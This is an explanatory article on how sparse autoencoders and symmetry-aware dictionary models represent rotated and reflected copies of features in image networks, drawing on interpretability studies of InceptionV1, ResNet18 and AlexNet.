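# Representing transformed features under group actions in sparse dictionary models of neural activations

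## What is a sparse dictionary model, and what does it mean to transform a feature?

A sparse dictionary model is a tool for analysing the internal state of a neural network. For each input, every layer of the network produces a list of numbers called the activation vector, which the model writes as a sum of a few vectors from a large learned set. Ideally, each vector in the set stands for one property of the input, such as a dog's snout or a curved edge. Networks that process images often represent many versions of the same property that differ only by a rotation or a reflection. For example, a network may have one detector for a curve that opens upwards and others for the same curve turned to different angles. The usual dictionary models treat these versions as unrelated. Since 2024, a few researchers have built dictionary models for network activations that use group theory, the branch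 of mathematics that deals with symmetry, to account for this relation.

These models belong to mechanistic interpretability, which tries to explain a trained network's behavior by its internal workings. Researchers in this field look for features, the properties of the input that a network represents, and circuits, the groups of connected components that compute those features. In *Naturally Occurring Equivariance in Neural Networks*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) traced a circuit in the image classifier InceptionV1 that combines detectors for curves of different orientations into a detector for circles.

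The field has practical aims as well as scientific ones. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) lists monitoring AI systems for signs of dangerous reasoning, editing their internal mechanisms, predicting their behaviour in new situations, and extracting knowledge that networks have learned but people lack, such as how proteins fold. It is unclear how achievable the safety aims are. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), many researchers assume that mechanistic understanding makes systems safer, but hardly any have tested this. Symmetry is most obviously relevant to the scientific aim, since a galaxy or a cell under a microscope has no right way up.

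### Features as directions

Researchers usually look for features as directions in activation space, which may involve many neurons at once. They do this because single neurons, the entries of the activation vector, are often hard to interpret. Some respond to one recognisable thing, but many are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated things.

The linear representation hypothesis holds that features are such directions. If $h(x)$ is the activation vector for an input $x$, then

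$$h(x) \approx \sum_i \alpha_i(x)\, v_i ,$$

where $v_i$ is the direction of feature $i$ and $\alpha_i(x)$ is the strength with which that feature is present. Only the step from features to activations has to be linear. Whether an image contains a dog's snout is a very nonlinear function of its pixels, as Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, are careful to point out. They also give a reason to expect linearity: a network consists mostly of linear maps with simple nonlinear functions between them, so a neuron in the next layer can pick out a linearly represented feature in a single step, which it could not do with a feature stored in a more tangled form.

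The definition of a feature is less settled. Elhage and colleagues were dissatisfied with both "any function of the input" and "any property that people understand". They preferred to define a feature as something that a sufficiently large network would reliably have a neuron dedicated to, and gave curve detectors as an example. They admitted that this definition is slightly circular.

The evidence for the hypothesis is mixed, and how well it supports the hypothesis depends on how strongly the hypothesis is stated. In its favour, Barez and colleagues cite findings that simple linear classifiers can read many concepts off activations, and that adding a single direction to the activations can change a network's behaviour as intended. They also list counterexamples, including features that occupy several dimensions. They conclude that linearity is a useful approximation in some settings but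 not a universal law, and that qualification applies to everything below.

A second hypothesis, superposition, is that networks represent more features than they have dimensions by using almost perpendicular directions. A space of $n$ dimensions has at most $n$ mutually perpendicular directions, but the number of *almost* perpendicular ones grows exponentially with $n$. Using these directions causes interference, meaning that when one feature is active, the others appear slightly active too.

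Elhage and colleagues produced the effect in a small network that compressed five features into two dimensions. When the features were usually all present, the network stored the two most important ones at right angles and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it stored four, as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five, as the corners of a pentagon.

The pentagon also shows why sparsity matters. Each direction has a cosine of 0.31 with its two neighbours and −0.81 with the other two. If only one feature is active, with strength 1, projecting the activation vector onto the five directions gives 1 for that feature, 0.31 for its neighbours and −0.81 for the rest. Subtracting 0.31 and then applying the ReLU function, which is standard in neural networks and sets negative values to zero, removes every false reading but also reduces the true one to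 0.69. If two features that are *not* neighbours are active together, each with strength 1, the projections are 1 − 0.81 = 0.19 for each of them and 0.31 + 0.31 = 0.62 for the inactive feature between them. The same filter then removes both active features and keeps the inactive one. Superposition is therefore useful only if such pairs are rarely active together.

*Emergent phases of superposition* (2026), one of several successors to *Toy Models*, uses the same kind of network with equally important features. It distinguishes partial superposition, where directions overlap but the network still leaves out some features, from full superposition, where the network represents them all. That large networks work this way remains a hypothesis. Polysemantic neurons do not prove it because, as Barez and colleagues note, neurons can become polysemantic even when a network has enough of them to give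 each feature its own.

### The sparse autoencoder

If activations are sparse sums of directions, one can try to recover the directions from the activations alone. The task is to find a matrix $D$ and, for each activation vector $h$, a vector $z$ with few nonzero entries such that $h \approx Dz$. This is an old problem in signal processing and neuroscience, and the classical methods solve it by searching for $z$ afresh for every $h$. That does not scale to large networks. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) therefore trains an encoder to compute $z$ directly:

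$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}\, h + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat h = b_{\text{dec}} + \sum_{i=1}^{C} z_i D_i .$$

Each entry $z_i$ is a latent, which is active when it is not zero. The vector $D_i$ that it adds to the reconstruction $\hat h$ is its dictionary vector. The bias vectors $b_{\text{enc}}$ and $b_{\text{dec}}$ are also trained. The number of latents $C$ is usually several times the dimension of $h$. A latent is an estimate of a feature, but it may be a poor estimate or not correspond to any feature.

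Training minimises the reconstruction error, and something has to keep the code sparse at the same time. One common choice adds an L1 penalty, the sum of the absolute values of the latents:

$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert h - \hat h \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \sum_i |z_i| .$$

The number $\lambda$ sets the balance between reconstruction error and sparsity. The number of active latents would be a more direct measure of sparsity, but its derivative is zero almost everywhere, so gradient descent cannot minimize it directly.

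Under the L1 formula as written, dividing every latent by ten and multiplying every dictionary vector by ten cuts the penalty to a tenth without changing the reconstruction or making the code sparser. *Aligned Training* (Brzozowski and Chung, 2026) describes the two standard fixes: holding every dictionary vector at length 1, or multiplying each latent's penalty by the length of its dictionary vector. With either fix, the penalty still lowers the values of latents that should be active along with those that should not, so active latents come out too small.

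TopK avoids this by dropping the penalty. The encoder keeps its $k$ largest outputs and sets the others to zero, so the user directly chooses the number of active latents. Published values of $k$ commonly lie between 32 and 150. The main symmetry-aware models differ in which method they use. *Group Crosscoders for Mechanistic Analysis of Symmetry* (Gorton, 2024) uses the length-weighted L1 penalty for a model that reads the activations for one image and reconstructs those for all its rotated and reflected versions. *Equivariant Sparse Autoencoders* (Erdogan and Lucic, 2025) uses TopK in an SAE trained to give all versions of an input the same code.

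Both forms of the objective reward accurate reconstruction from few latents, but neither requires latents to correspond to features. Brzozowski and Chung found that about 20% of the latents in standard ReLU SAEs with roughly 4,000 latents never became active on any input, and two SAEs that differ only in their random starting point often end up with different dictionaries. More important for this subject, the dictionary is an unordered list, because swapping two latents along with their encoder weights and dictionary vectors does not change the loss. Even if one entry happens to be an exact quarter turn of another, nothing in the training objective reflects that relationship.

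### Groups, orbits and stabilisers

In group theory, a group is a set of transformations that contains the identity (which changes nothing), the inverse of each member, and the composition of any two members. Composition must also be associative, which it always is for transformations. The rotations by 0, 90, 180 and 270 degrees form a group with four elements. The rotations by multiples of 22.5 degrees form a group with 16 elements, and adding 16 reflections gives a dihedral group with 32. Names for dihedral groups vary. Gorton writes $D_{32}$ for the one with 16 rotations, but Erdogan and Lucic's $D_4$ has four rotations, so it is safer to state the number of rotations.

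A group action is a rule by which each group element $g$ maps an image $x$ to an image $gx$. Applying $h$ and then $g$ must have the same effect as applying the single element $gh$. Quarter turns of a square image meet this requirement exactly because they only move pixels. A turn of 22.5 degrees meets it only approximately, because it requires interpolation between pixels and pushes the corners out of the frame. Gorton dealt with the edges by taking activations only from within a circular region.

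The orbit of an image is the set of all its transformed versions, $\{gx : g \in G\}$. Its stabiliser is the set of group elements that leave it as it was. Both terms apply equally to features: the orbit of a curve feature contains the same curve at every orientation the group provides. The two sets are connected by a simple rule:

$$\text{number of distinct versions} = \frac{\text{number of elements in the group}}{\text{number of elements in the stabiliser}} .$$

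The reason is short. Two elements $g$ and $h$ turn a feature into the same version exactly when applying $h$ and then undoing $g$ leaves the feature unchanged, that is, when $g^{-1}h$ belongs to the stabiliser. Each version therefore arises from as many group elements as the stabiliser contains. For the group of 16 rotations this gives:

| Feature | Rotations that leave it unchanged | Distinct versions |
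|---|---|---|
| Curve (an arc) | 0° | 16 |
| Straight line | 0°, 180° | 8 |
| Square hatching | 0°, 90°, 180°, 270° | 4 |
| Round blob | all 16 | 1 |

Trained networks show this pattern. Olah and colleagues report that line detectors in InceptionV1 repeat after a rotation of 180 degrees and hatch-texture detectors after 90. Gorton found that curve features in the same network repeat only after a full rotation.

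Adding the 16 reflections doubles the size of the group but doesn't always double the number of versions of a feature. An arc is its own mirror image about its axis, so if that axis is one of the group's mirror lines, the stabiliser grows to two elements and the count stays at 32 / 2 = 16. Half a turn maps an S-shaped curve onto itself but no reflection does, so the curve has 8 versions under the rotations alone and 16 under the dihedral group, half of them left-handed and half right-handed.

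The remaining terms describe how a function responds when its input changes. A function $f$ is invariant if $f(gx) = f(x)$. The average brightness of an image is invariant under quarter turns. It is equivariant if $f(gx) = g f(x)$, so that transforming the input transforms the output in a corresponding way: rotate a photograph by 90 degrees and its edge map rotates by 90 degrees. The $g$ on the right acts on outputs, which need not be images. For the activations of a network layer, equivariance in the form used here means that there is a matrix $\rho(g)$ for each group element such that

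$$h(gx) = \rho(g)\, h(x) \quad \text{for every input } x .$$

The activation-space map $\rho(g)$ should respect composition, as the action on images does, so that $\rho(gh) = \rho(g)\rho(h)$. An invariant layer is the special case in which every $\rho(g)$ is the identity matrix.

Such a matrix may not exist. Rotating an image is a linear operation on its pixels, but the layers between pixels and activations are nonlinear. If two images produce identical activations but their rotated versions produce different ones, no function, linear or not, can map the original activations to the rotated ones. Erdogan and Lucic hypothesize that a linear map explains most of the change.

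### Four curve neurons

A small example shows $\rho(g)$ at work. Take four neurons that respond to the same curve at 0, 90, 180 and 270 degrees, and list their activations in that order. Olah and colleagues picked out four such curve detectors in InceptionV1, because their even spacing makes the pattern easy to see. Suppose an image contains a strong curve at 0 degrees and a faint one at 90, and let $g$ be a rotation by 90 degrees in the direction in which the labels increase. The strong curve moves to 90 degrees and the faint one to 180:

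$$
\underbrace{\begin{pmatrix}0\\0.9\\0.3\\0\end{pmatrix}}_{h(gx)}
=
\underbrace{\begin{pmatrix}0&0&0&1\\1&0&0&0\\0&1&0&0\\0&0&1&0\end{pmatrix}}_{\rho(g)}
\underbrace{\begin{pmatrix}0.9\\0.3\\0\\0\end{pmatrix}}_{h(x)} .
$$

The matrix is a permutation. It hands each neuron's activation to the next neuron and the last one's back to the first. Its square describes the half turn and gives (0, 0, 0.9, 0.3), and its fourth power is the identity, as it should be after a full circle. The four activations are equivariant. Their sum, 1.2 at every orientation, is invariant, so a later neuron that weighted all four equally would not react to the rotation at all. (In a convolutional network, which computes the same neurons at every position in the image, this describes the position at the centre of the rotation. Elsewhere one must also follow the point as it moves.)

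The permutation is an idealisation, but real curve neurons come close to it. Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2020), in *Curve Detectors*, rotated images that activate these neurons and found that each has a bell-shaped response around its preferred orientation. As one neuron's response fades, the next neuron's grows. The neuron they studied most closely was near its firing threshold when a curve was about 45 degrees from its preferred orientation. The layer has ten of these neurons rather than four, and they do not cover every orientation.

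The narrow response also limits which groups the four neurons can support. Suppose a curve halfway between two preferred orientations gives each of the two corresponding neurons an activation of 0.1. A 45-degree turn then takes (0.9, 0, 0, 0) to (0.1, 0.1, 0, 0), and (0, 0.9, 0, 0) to (0, 0.1, 0.1, 0). If a matrix does both, applying it twice to the first vector gives roughly (0.01, 0.02, 0.01, 0), but two 45-degree turns should give (0, 0.9, 0, 0). So $\rho$ exists on these neurons for the group of four rotations but not for the group of eight. Whether it exists depends on how finely the network's own copies sample the circle, as well as on the group.

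The curve at 0 degrees has the dictionary vector $D_0 = (1, 0, 0, 0)$, and repeatedly applying $\rho(g)$ gives the others: $D_{90} = \rho(g) D_0$, $D_{180} = \rho(g)^2 D_0$, $D_{270} = \rho(g)^3 D_0$. When features are in superposition, their dictionary vectors spread over many neurons and a general matrix replaces the permutation, but the copies are related in the same way.

One can therefore store all four vectors, or store only $D_0$ and the matrix. Storing all four requires no assumption about the network, but it uses four entries for one kind of curve, and the dictionary doesn't record that they are related. A less regular shape can need up to 32 entries under the dihedral group with 16 rotations. Storing the matrix works only if such a matrix exists, at least approximately. If it does, the same matrix applies to every feature in the layer, and the code for a single curve shrinks to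 a strength and an orientation. However, a model that applies one rotation to the whole image would still need a second latent for the faint curve in the example, because the image contains two curves at right angles and no single rotation of $D_0$ yields both.

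## Do trained networks contain transformed copies of the same feature?

Many trained networks contain transformed copies of the same feature, although the copies are rarely exact. Olah and colleagues report finding at least some in every network they studied that was trained on natural images. Their main examples come from InceptionV1, which was trained to classify photographs from ImageNet, a large labelled collection. Nothing in its architecture makes one curve detector a rotated copy of another, so this relationship must have arisen in training. Whether a dictionary model can use the copies depends on how exact they are and which layers contain them.

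### The feature families of InceptionV1

Rotated copies are most common in the early layers. The ten curve detectors form one family. Other families respond to lines, to edges, or to boundaries with fine detail on one side and coarse patterns on the other (high-low frequency detectors). Line and edge detectors repeat after half a turn, but high-low frequency detectors repeat only after a full turn because half a turn swaps their two sides.

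Some families vary in colour instead. A colour centre-surround unit responds to one hue in the middle and the opposite hue around it. The network has versions for different hues up to the seventh or eighth layer, and shifting every hue by the same angle on the colour wheel turns one version into another. This shift is a group action, as rotation is, though rotation leaves these units unchanged.

Colour-contrast units vary in both hue and orientation. Such a unit responds to one hue on one side and the opposite hue on the other, say red on the left and cyan on the right. Rotating the unit by 180 degrees swaps the two colours, and so does shifting all hues by 180 degrees. Doing both restores the original unit, so the combination belongs to the unit's stabiliser. With eight hue shifts and eight rotations, the combined group has 64 elements, but the unit has only 64 / 2 = 32 distinct versions.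 A dictionary with one entry per group element would list each version twice.

In the middle layers, mirrored pairs replace rotated families as the most prominent kind of transformed copy. The network has separate detectors for dog snouts facing left and right, for the two kinds of S-curve, and for a human to the left or right of an animal. This is probably because photographs often show dogs facing either way but seldom show them upside down.

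Copies of a feature at different scales are usually in different layers. For example, InceptionV1 detects small circles in early layers and large ones in late layers. The equation $h(gx) = \rho(g)h(x)$ does not cover this case because it describes a single layer, and no matrix acting on an early layer can produce the activation of a neuron in a later one.

### What the rotation test can and cannot establish

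Two neurons may look like rotated copies without behaving like them. Olah and colleagues therefore recommend the rotation experiment that Cammarata and colleagues ran on the curve detectors, which did behave like rotated copies. Before running it, researchers must find the family of apparent copies by inspecting neurons by hand.

Olah and colleagues also predicted that if the families in the original network were real, a network with rotation built in would learn similar features. They tested this by training a network loosely based on InceptionV1 in which half the neurons had 16 rotated copies by construction and the rest were rotation-invariant. It classified images very badly because nobody had tuned it, but it learned features that the researchers judged by eye to be counterparts of the curve detectors, along with detectors for boundaries, sharp protruding curves and fur parting in a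 particular direction.

Olah and colleagues report that some families are missing copies. One member of a family may also have slightly different connections from the others, so treating them all as equivalent can hide that difference. Other variations don't form a mathematical group. For example, InceptionV1 has dog-head detectors for long and short snouts, and a network trained on scenes has units that differ by camera perspective. These variations are mathematically different from rotated copies, although Olah and colleagues consider them essentially the same phenomenon. There is no rule for lengthening the snout in an arbitrary image, and repeated lengthening never brings back the short one. A dictionary model built on a symmetry group therefore has no natural way to represent these variations.

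### Some of the missing copies are there after all

The holes may partly result from surveying individual neurons, which will miss any curve features the network stores in superposition. Gorton (2024), in *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, looked for such features by training SAEs on five early layers.

The curve detectors are concentrated in the 5×5 branch of mixed3b, a layer that splits into parallel branches with filters of different sizes. Gorton trained an SAE on that branch, using eight times as many latents as the branch has neurons. She measured how the latents responded to synthetic curves of many orientations and radii, as earlier researchers had done for the neurons. Some latents closely matched the known curve neurons, while others responded to orientations for which there was no curve neuron.

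One polysemantic neuron in the same branch was already known to respond to curves in two very different orientations. The SAE split it mainly into three latents, one for each orientation and a third that still responded to both. Gorton suspected that the third latent was a failure of the SAE, so she trained two more SAEs with stronger sparsity penalties. As the penalty increased, the maximum activation of the double-curve latent fell and the maximum activations of the two single-curve latents rose, which supports her suspicion.

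She presents these results as examples and doesn't claim to have systematically shown a general trend. A later experiment undermined her assumption that each feature stays within one branch. When she trained an SAE on all branches of mixed3b together, even the most specialised latent had only about 80% of its positive weight on the 5×5 branch. Curve detectors were among the most concentrated. An SAE trained on one branch can therefore miss features that span several.

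This mostly supports the case for symmetry. If other neurons carry part of the information about curves, a matrix acting on the whole layer may describe rotation better than one that only permutes the ten curve neurons, because it may not have to skip the gaps between the orientations those neurons detect.

### Copies at two scales in ResNet18

ResNet18, another image classifier, can combine copies of a feature from different depths because each of its blocks adds its input to its processed result, channel by channel. A channel is one neuron applied at every position in the image. If a channel responds to a small version of a feature in the block's input and a large version in the processed result, the sum will respond to both. Longon (2025) looked for such channels in *Naturally Computed Scale Invariance in the Residual Stream of ResNet18*.

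Longon used an optimisation procedure to generate an image that strongly activates each channel at the block's input, and another for the same channel just before the addition. A channel had to meet two conditions:

- Enlarging the first image twofold increases the channel's response just before the addition.
- After the addition, the responses to the two images differ by less than a factor of 1.5.

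Six channels passed in block 1.1, two in block 2.0, 23 in block 2.1 and 46 in block 3.1. In blocks 2.1 and 3.1, that is about 18% of the channels. Longon doesn't estimate how many channels would pass by chance, and the counts can vary between runs because the generated images vary.

To test whether these channels matter, Longon replaced their activations in blocks 2.1 and 3.1 with average values, and did the same to an equal number of randomly chosen other channels for comparison. Compared with replacing the random channels, replacing the scale-invariant ones hurt accuracy more on enlarged images than on normal ones. The difference was small but appeared at every enlargement tested, from 10% to 50%. Longon calls the findings tentative because the selection relies on generated images and other mechanisms may contribute to the network's tolerance of scale. The study provides stronger evidence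 that some channels combine two scales than that ResNet18 has a full family of scaled copies.

### From single features to whole layers

All these studies start from individual features. Lenc and Vedaldi (2014), in *Understanding image representations by measuring their equivariance and equivalence*, instead asked whether a transformation acts in a simple way on an entire layer. They studied AlexNet, an early deep image classifier, years before the InceptionV1 families were known.

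They transformed an image, computed its activations at one layer, applied a fitted linear map meant to undo the transformation, and passed the result to the remaining layers. The map first moved each activation to its new position and then mixed the channels with a set of small linear filters. If it worked perfectly, the network would classify the transformed images as well as the originals. AlexNet's first guess was wrong for 43% of normal images and for 75% of images rotated by 90 degrees. The fitted maps recovered most of the loss:

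| Convolutional layer | Error on images rotated by 90°, with the map | Channels roughly invariant to 90° rotation | Channels roughly invariant to horizontal flips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 44% | 44% | 54% |
| 2 | 46% | 11% | 51% |
| 3 | 47% | 31% | 62% |
| 4 | 49% | 26% | 89% |
| 5 | 53% | 22% | 99.6% |

Lenc and Vedaldi counted invariant channels by treating as many channels as possible as unchanged by the transformation without letting classification performance drop by more than 5%. The last two columns differ more in deeper layers. By the fifth layer, almost every channel is invariant to horizontal flips, and flipped images need no map, since the error without one is only 44%. Few channels are invariant to quarter turns, and the map for those turns works less well than in earlier layers. Lenc and Vedaldi suggest that deeper layers are more specialised, so a perfect map may not exist there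 for transformations that were absent from training.

These results don't show that the layers consist of transformed copies of the same features. If the copies were exact, the map would only move positions and permute channels. In HOG, an older hand-designed image description based on local edge directions, the map for a horizontal flip is exactly a permutation. For some rotations of HOG, the best maps predicted each output from only five inputs. In AlexNet's early layers, the best maps used 25 inputs per output, so they were much further from a permutation. This could be because features are spread over many neurons or because the copies are inexact.

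Lenc and Vedaldi trained the maps to restore classification, so the error rates also don't measure how accurately the maps reproduce activations. When they instead trained maps for vertical flips to reproduce the activations, the maps for the third layer onwards had smaller reconstruction errors but led to worse classification. Erdogan and Lucic later measured the fit to the activations directly. Lenc and Vedaldi also fitted their maps before the ReLU, because fitting them after it was harder.

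### Why the symmetry is never quite exact

Even the symmetry that convolution is supposed to guarantee is imperfect. Gruver, Finzi and colleagues (2022), in *The Lie Derivative for Measuring Learned Equivariance*, measured how strongly networks violate equivariance under very small transformations. Let $g_t$ be a rotation by a small angle $t$, or a shift by a small distance $t$. If $f$ is equivariant, transforming the input by $g_t$ and then undoing the transformation on the output gives $f(x)$ again, whatever the value of $t$. The Lie derivative is the rate at which the result departs from $f(x)$:

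$$\mathcal{L}f(x) = \left.\frac{d}{dt}\right|_{t=0} \rho(g_t)^{-1} f(g_t x) .$$

The Lie derivative is zero for an equivariant function. Gruver and colleagues averaged its squared length over images and divided by the number of outputs. A classifier's scores should not change when the image moves slightly, so $\rho(g_t)$ is the identity for the scores, and the measure tests invariance.

They traced many of the violations to aliasing, which happens when a grid is too coarse for the pattern it samples. Suppose a wave completes seven cycles across an image but the grid has only eight points. The samples are identical to those of a wave with one cycle. If the image shifts to the right by 1% of its width, the sampled pattern moves 7% to the left. Networks cause aliasing when they reduce the resolution of their activations and when they apply functions such as ReLU, whose sharp corners add fine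 detail that the grid cannot hold. In the classifier ResNet-50, each layer's share of the error was almost the same for shifts as for rotations and other transformations, which suggests a common cause.

Aliasing can't be the full explanation for quarter turns, which are exact on a square grid, but it limits how accurately any matrix $\rho(g)$ can describe finer rotations.

Gruver and colleagues also compared 410 image classifiers. More accurate models tended to be more equivariant. At equal accuracy, convolutional networks had no significant advantage over vision transformers, which divide an image into patches and process them without a built-in rule for shifts. Larger models, more data and better training often reduced equivariance error more than a filter designed to prevent aliasing. The error was larger on test images than on training images, and larger still on medical images unlike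 anything in the training set, so symmetry learned from data is partly specific to that data.

For hidden layers, Gruver and colleagues assumed that when an image rotates, each channel's activation map rotates but stays in the same channel. In a family of curve detectors, activity also moves between channels. The method counts that as an error, so a low equivariance score is not evidence against rotated copies. Schlesinger, Gatterbauer and Walters (2026) demonstrated the problem in *Measuring Learned Equivariance*, using networks that process sets of points. A network built to be exactly rotation-equivariant received the worst score of four, and an untrained network received the best.

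### Which layers contain the copies

Bruintjes, Motyka and van Gemert (2023) automated the search for copies in *What Affects Learned Equivariance in Deep Image Recognition Models?* For each channel, they computed its activations on a rotated image. They then rotated the channels' activations on the original image and found the channel whose rotated activations correlated most strongly with the first set. They separately measured how well each channel matched itself, to distinguish rotated copies from invariant channels.

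In the early and middle layers of a small convolutional network trained on handwritten digits, matches with other channels were much stronger than matches with the same channel. Equivariance declined with depth until the point near the output where the network averaged over all positions. Randomly rotating the training digits by quarter turns made no visible difference before the late layers, so the early copies don't seem to depend on rotated training examples. They more likely come from the images themselves, since even upright digits contain strokes at many angles.

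The same team examined six networks trained on ImageNet, and all had more equivariance without invariance in their early parts than in their late parts. The four convolutional networks had more rotation equivariance in their hidden layers than the vision transformer or the MLP-Mixer, a related design that also works on patches. This is compatible with the 410-model comparison, which concerned the networks' outputs, because a network can produce stable outputs without containing orderly families of copies. In Bruintjes and colleagues' data, the vision transformer had the most rotation equivariance after the final averaging step.

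The matching score can suggest copies that don't exist, because choosing the best match among hundreds of channels will find some correlation by chance. It can also miss copies in superposition, such as the extra curve features that Gorton found, because it compares single channels. Bruintjes and colleagues tested only rotations by multiples of 90 degrees, and their score doesn't check whether following the 90-degree match twice leads to the same channel as the 180-degree match, as a group action would require.

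Later work also found that depth matters, but measured something slightly different. Lin, Farrahi and Cai (2026), in *SEIS*, tested how much of a layer's spatial layout can be linearly recovered after a rotation of up to 15 degrees combined with a small shift and change of size. In ResNet-101, their equivariance score fell from 0.94 in the early layers to 0.51 at the end, out of a maximum of 1. In a vision transformer, it started at 0.44, rose to about 0.59 in the middle and ended at 0.47. Because the method compares each channel with itself, it also fails when activity moves between channels, as Schlesinger and colleagues confirmed. The decline in ResNet-101 shows that spatial detail is lost, but rotated copies may not disappear at the same rate.

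Schlesinger and colleagues' own measure doesn't require choosing a particular $\rho(g)$. For a batch of images, it compares the similarities between all pairs of activation vectors before and after rotation. If $\rho(g)$ preserves lengths and angles, as every permutation does, the two sets of similarities are identical and the score is 1. A lower score rules out exact equivariance under any such $\rho(g)$, but a score of 1 doesn't identify which $\rho(g)$ applies. They found with this measure that training on rotated data made the final layer more equivariant on most tasks, though not on adding colour to grey images.

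A poor linear fit can be misleading, because features that transform linearly in one layer may not do so in the next. Suppose a rotation linearly maps two activations $a$ and $b$ to $(a+b)/\sqrt{2}$ and $(b-a)/\sqrt{2}$. If the next layer stores only their squares, the first becomes $(a^2 + 2ab + b^2)/2$. The term $2ab$ is not a linear combination of $a^2$ and $b^2$, so the squares have no matrix $\rho(g)$, even though the activations in the layer before had an exact one.

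On present evidence, the early layers of convolutional networks are the best place to look for rotated copies of a feature, and a dictionary model should assume no more than an approximate match between them. In the middle layers of networks trained on upright photographs, left-right reflection is a safer choice of group than rotation. Near the output, many channels' activations stay the same when the image is flipped, so there are few mirrored copies to find.

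## What does an ordinary sparse autoencoder do with a feature that has many orientations?

An ordinary sparse autoencoder tends to learn a separate latent for each version of the feature. If only latent $i$ is active, the reconstruction (leaving aside the bias $b_{\text{dec}}$) is a multiple of $D_i$. Two versions of a curve that point in different directions in activation space can't both be multiples of the same vector, so reconstructing every version exactly with one active latent requires as many latents as there are versions.

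An SAE can represent a feature's versions with fewer latents if it activates more of them at once. Suppose eight versions lie in a plane at 45-degree steps. Four latents, pointing both ways along two axes, can reconstruct all eight exactly, but each diagonal version then needs two active latents with a value of 0.71 each. This averages 1.5 active latents and an L1 penalty of 1.21λ, compared with one active latent and a penalty of λ if each version has its own. Under TopK, giving each version its own latent lets the SAE use one more latent for something else in the image whenever a diagonal version appears.

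According to Erdogan and Lucic, an ordinary sparse autoencoder uses roughly one latent per group element for each feature that changes under the group. The exact number is the size of the feature's orbit, so under 16 rotations the curve, line, hatching and blob from the earlier table take 29 latents in total.

The SAE also has to learn each of these latents separately. Training changes a dictionary vector only on inputs that activate its latent, so upright curves that don't activate a tilted-curve latent don't help train it. If curves appear at 1% of image positions and all 16 orientations are equally common, each latent is trained on only one in every 1,600 positions.

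### Too few latents

When there aren't enough latents, some have to cover several versions. Suppose a single latent represents two equally common versions, each of length 1, that never occur together and are 45 degrees apart in activation space. A dictionary vector halfway between them leaves a mean squared error of 0.15, compared with 0.25 for a vector pointing at one of them. Training therefore favors the halfway direction unless the sparsity penalty is heavy, and the resulting latent detects the curve without showing which of the two orientations it has.

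If the two versions are perpendicular, a latent that mixes them and a latent dedicated to one of them both leave an error of 0.5. The L1 penalty then favours the dedicated latent, because it activates at 1 on one input and 0 on the other, while the mixed latent activates at 0.71 on both. This fits Gorton's double-curve latent, which weakened as she raised the penalty, although her SAE also had a latent for each orientation.

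### Too many similar directions

Giving every version its own latent creates a different problem, because similar dictionary vectors make it hard to tell which of them produced a given activation vector. If 16 versions are evenly spaced in a plane, neighbouring dictionary vectors have a cosine of 0.92. Two curves of strength 1, at 0 and 45 degrees in that plane, add up to the same vector as one curve of strength 1.85 at 22.5 degrees. The sparsest code contains only the single curve, even when the image contains two.

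The theorems that guarantee correct recovery don't cover a feature with many orientations in a plane. *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) cites a classical condition under which codes with $k$ active latents are unique, which requires any $k$ dictionary vectors to be nearly perpendicular to one another. The paper also proves that codes can remain ambiguous even if an SAE learns a perfectly stable dictionary. *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (2026) cites a proof that SAEs recover extremely sparse features whose directions have no positive dot products with one another. Neighbouring versions in the plane fail both requirements. Recovery isn't necessarily impossible, because these conditions are sufficient but not necessary. A real family may also spread over more than two dimensions, and the versions in the earlier four-neuron example were perpendicular.

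### Why several dictionaries fit equally well

Symmetry also makes the choice of dictionary ambiguous. If $\rho(g)$ preserves lengths and angles, and transformed inputs are as common as the originals, we can transform a trained SAE without changing its average loss. We replace every dictionary vector $D_i$ by $\rho(g)D_i$, the encoder matrix $W_{\text{enc}}$ by $W_{\text{enc}}\,\rho(g)^{-1}$, and $b_{\text{dec}}$ by $\rho(g)b_{\text{dec}}$. The new SAE gives $\rho(g)h$ the same code that the old one gave $h$, with an error of the same size.

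This change only reorders the list if the dictionary contains every version of each feature, but if it contains only some versions, the result is a different dictionary that fits just as well. Four evenly spaced latents for a curve with 16 orientations could sit at 0, 90, 180 and 270 degrees, or at those angles shifted by 22.5, 45 or 67.5 degrees. For a feature that can take any angle, there are infinitely many possible sets. Real photographs don't contain all orientations equally often, so the sets rarely fit exactly equally well, but a small difference in loss may not be enough for every training run to produce the same one.

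SAEs trained on language models can vary a lot between training runs. Paulo and Belrose (*Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, 2025) found that SAEs with 131,000 latents, trained on a layer of Llama 3 8B from different random starting points, shared only 30% of their features. TopK SAEs varied more between runs than ReLU SAEs with an L1 penalty, even at the same sparsity.

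In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 TopK SAEs on one layer of GPT-2 to examine what the unshared latents have in common. They counted a latent as reappearing in another SAE if that SAE had a dictionary vector with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 to the latent's own. On average, a latent reappeared in about 75% of the other SAEs. The latents that almost never reappeared still lay in a lower-dimensional region that was similar from run to run. In synthetic data with low-dimensional features, SAEs also found the right subspaces but divided them into different latents each time.

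One would expect this pattern if each run placed its latents at different angles around the same circle. But the pattern isn't evidence that rotation causes the variation in GPT-2, where the unstable latents mostly responded to rare surface patterns such as word fragments and had little effect on the model's predictions.

### Tiling a circle

A curve can be rotated by any angle, so a curve feature has a continuous family of versions. If the family forms a circle in activation space, no finite set of latents can give each version its own direction. The latents can only tile the circle, each covering an arc.

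Take $n$ unit vectors evenly spaced around a circle of radius 1, and allow one active latent. For a point at an angle $\theta$ from the nearest vector, the best value of the latent is $\cos\theta$, which leaves a squared error of $\sin^2\theta$. Each latent covers the angles from $-\pi/n$ to $\pi/n$, so if all orientations are equally common, the mean squared error is

$$\frac{n}{2\pi}\int_{-\pi/n}^{\pi/n}\sin^2\theta\, d\theta \;=\; \frac12-\frac{n\,\sin(2\pi/n)}{4\pi}.$$

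| Latents | Cosine between neighbours | Mean squared error, one active latent | Mean sum of latents, exact reconstruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0 | 0.182 | 1.273 |
| 8 | 0.707 | 0.050 | 1.055 |
| 16 | 0.924 | 0.013 | 1.013 |
| 32 | 0.981 | 0.003 | 1.003 |

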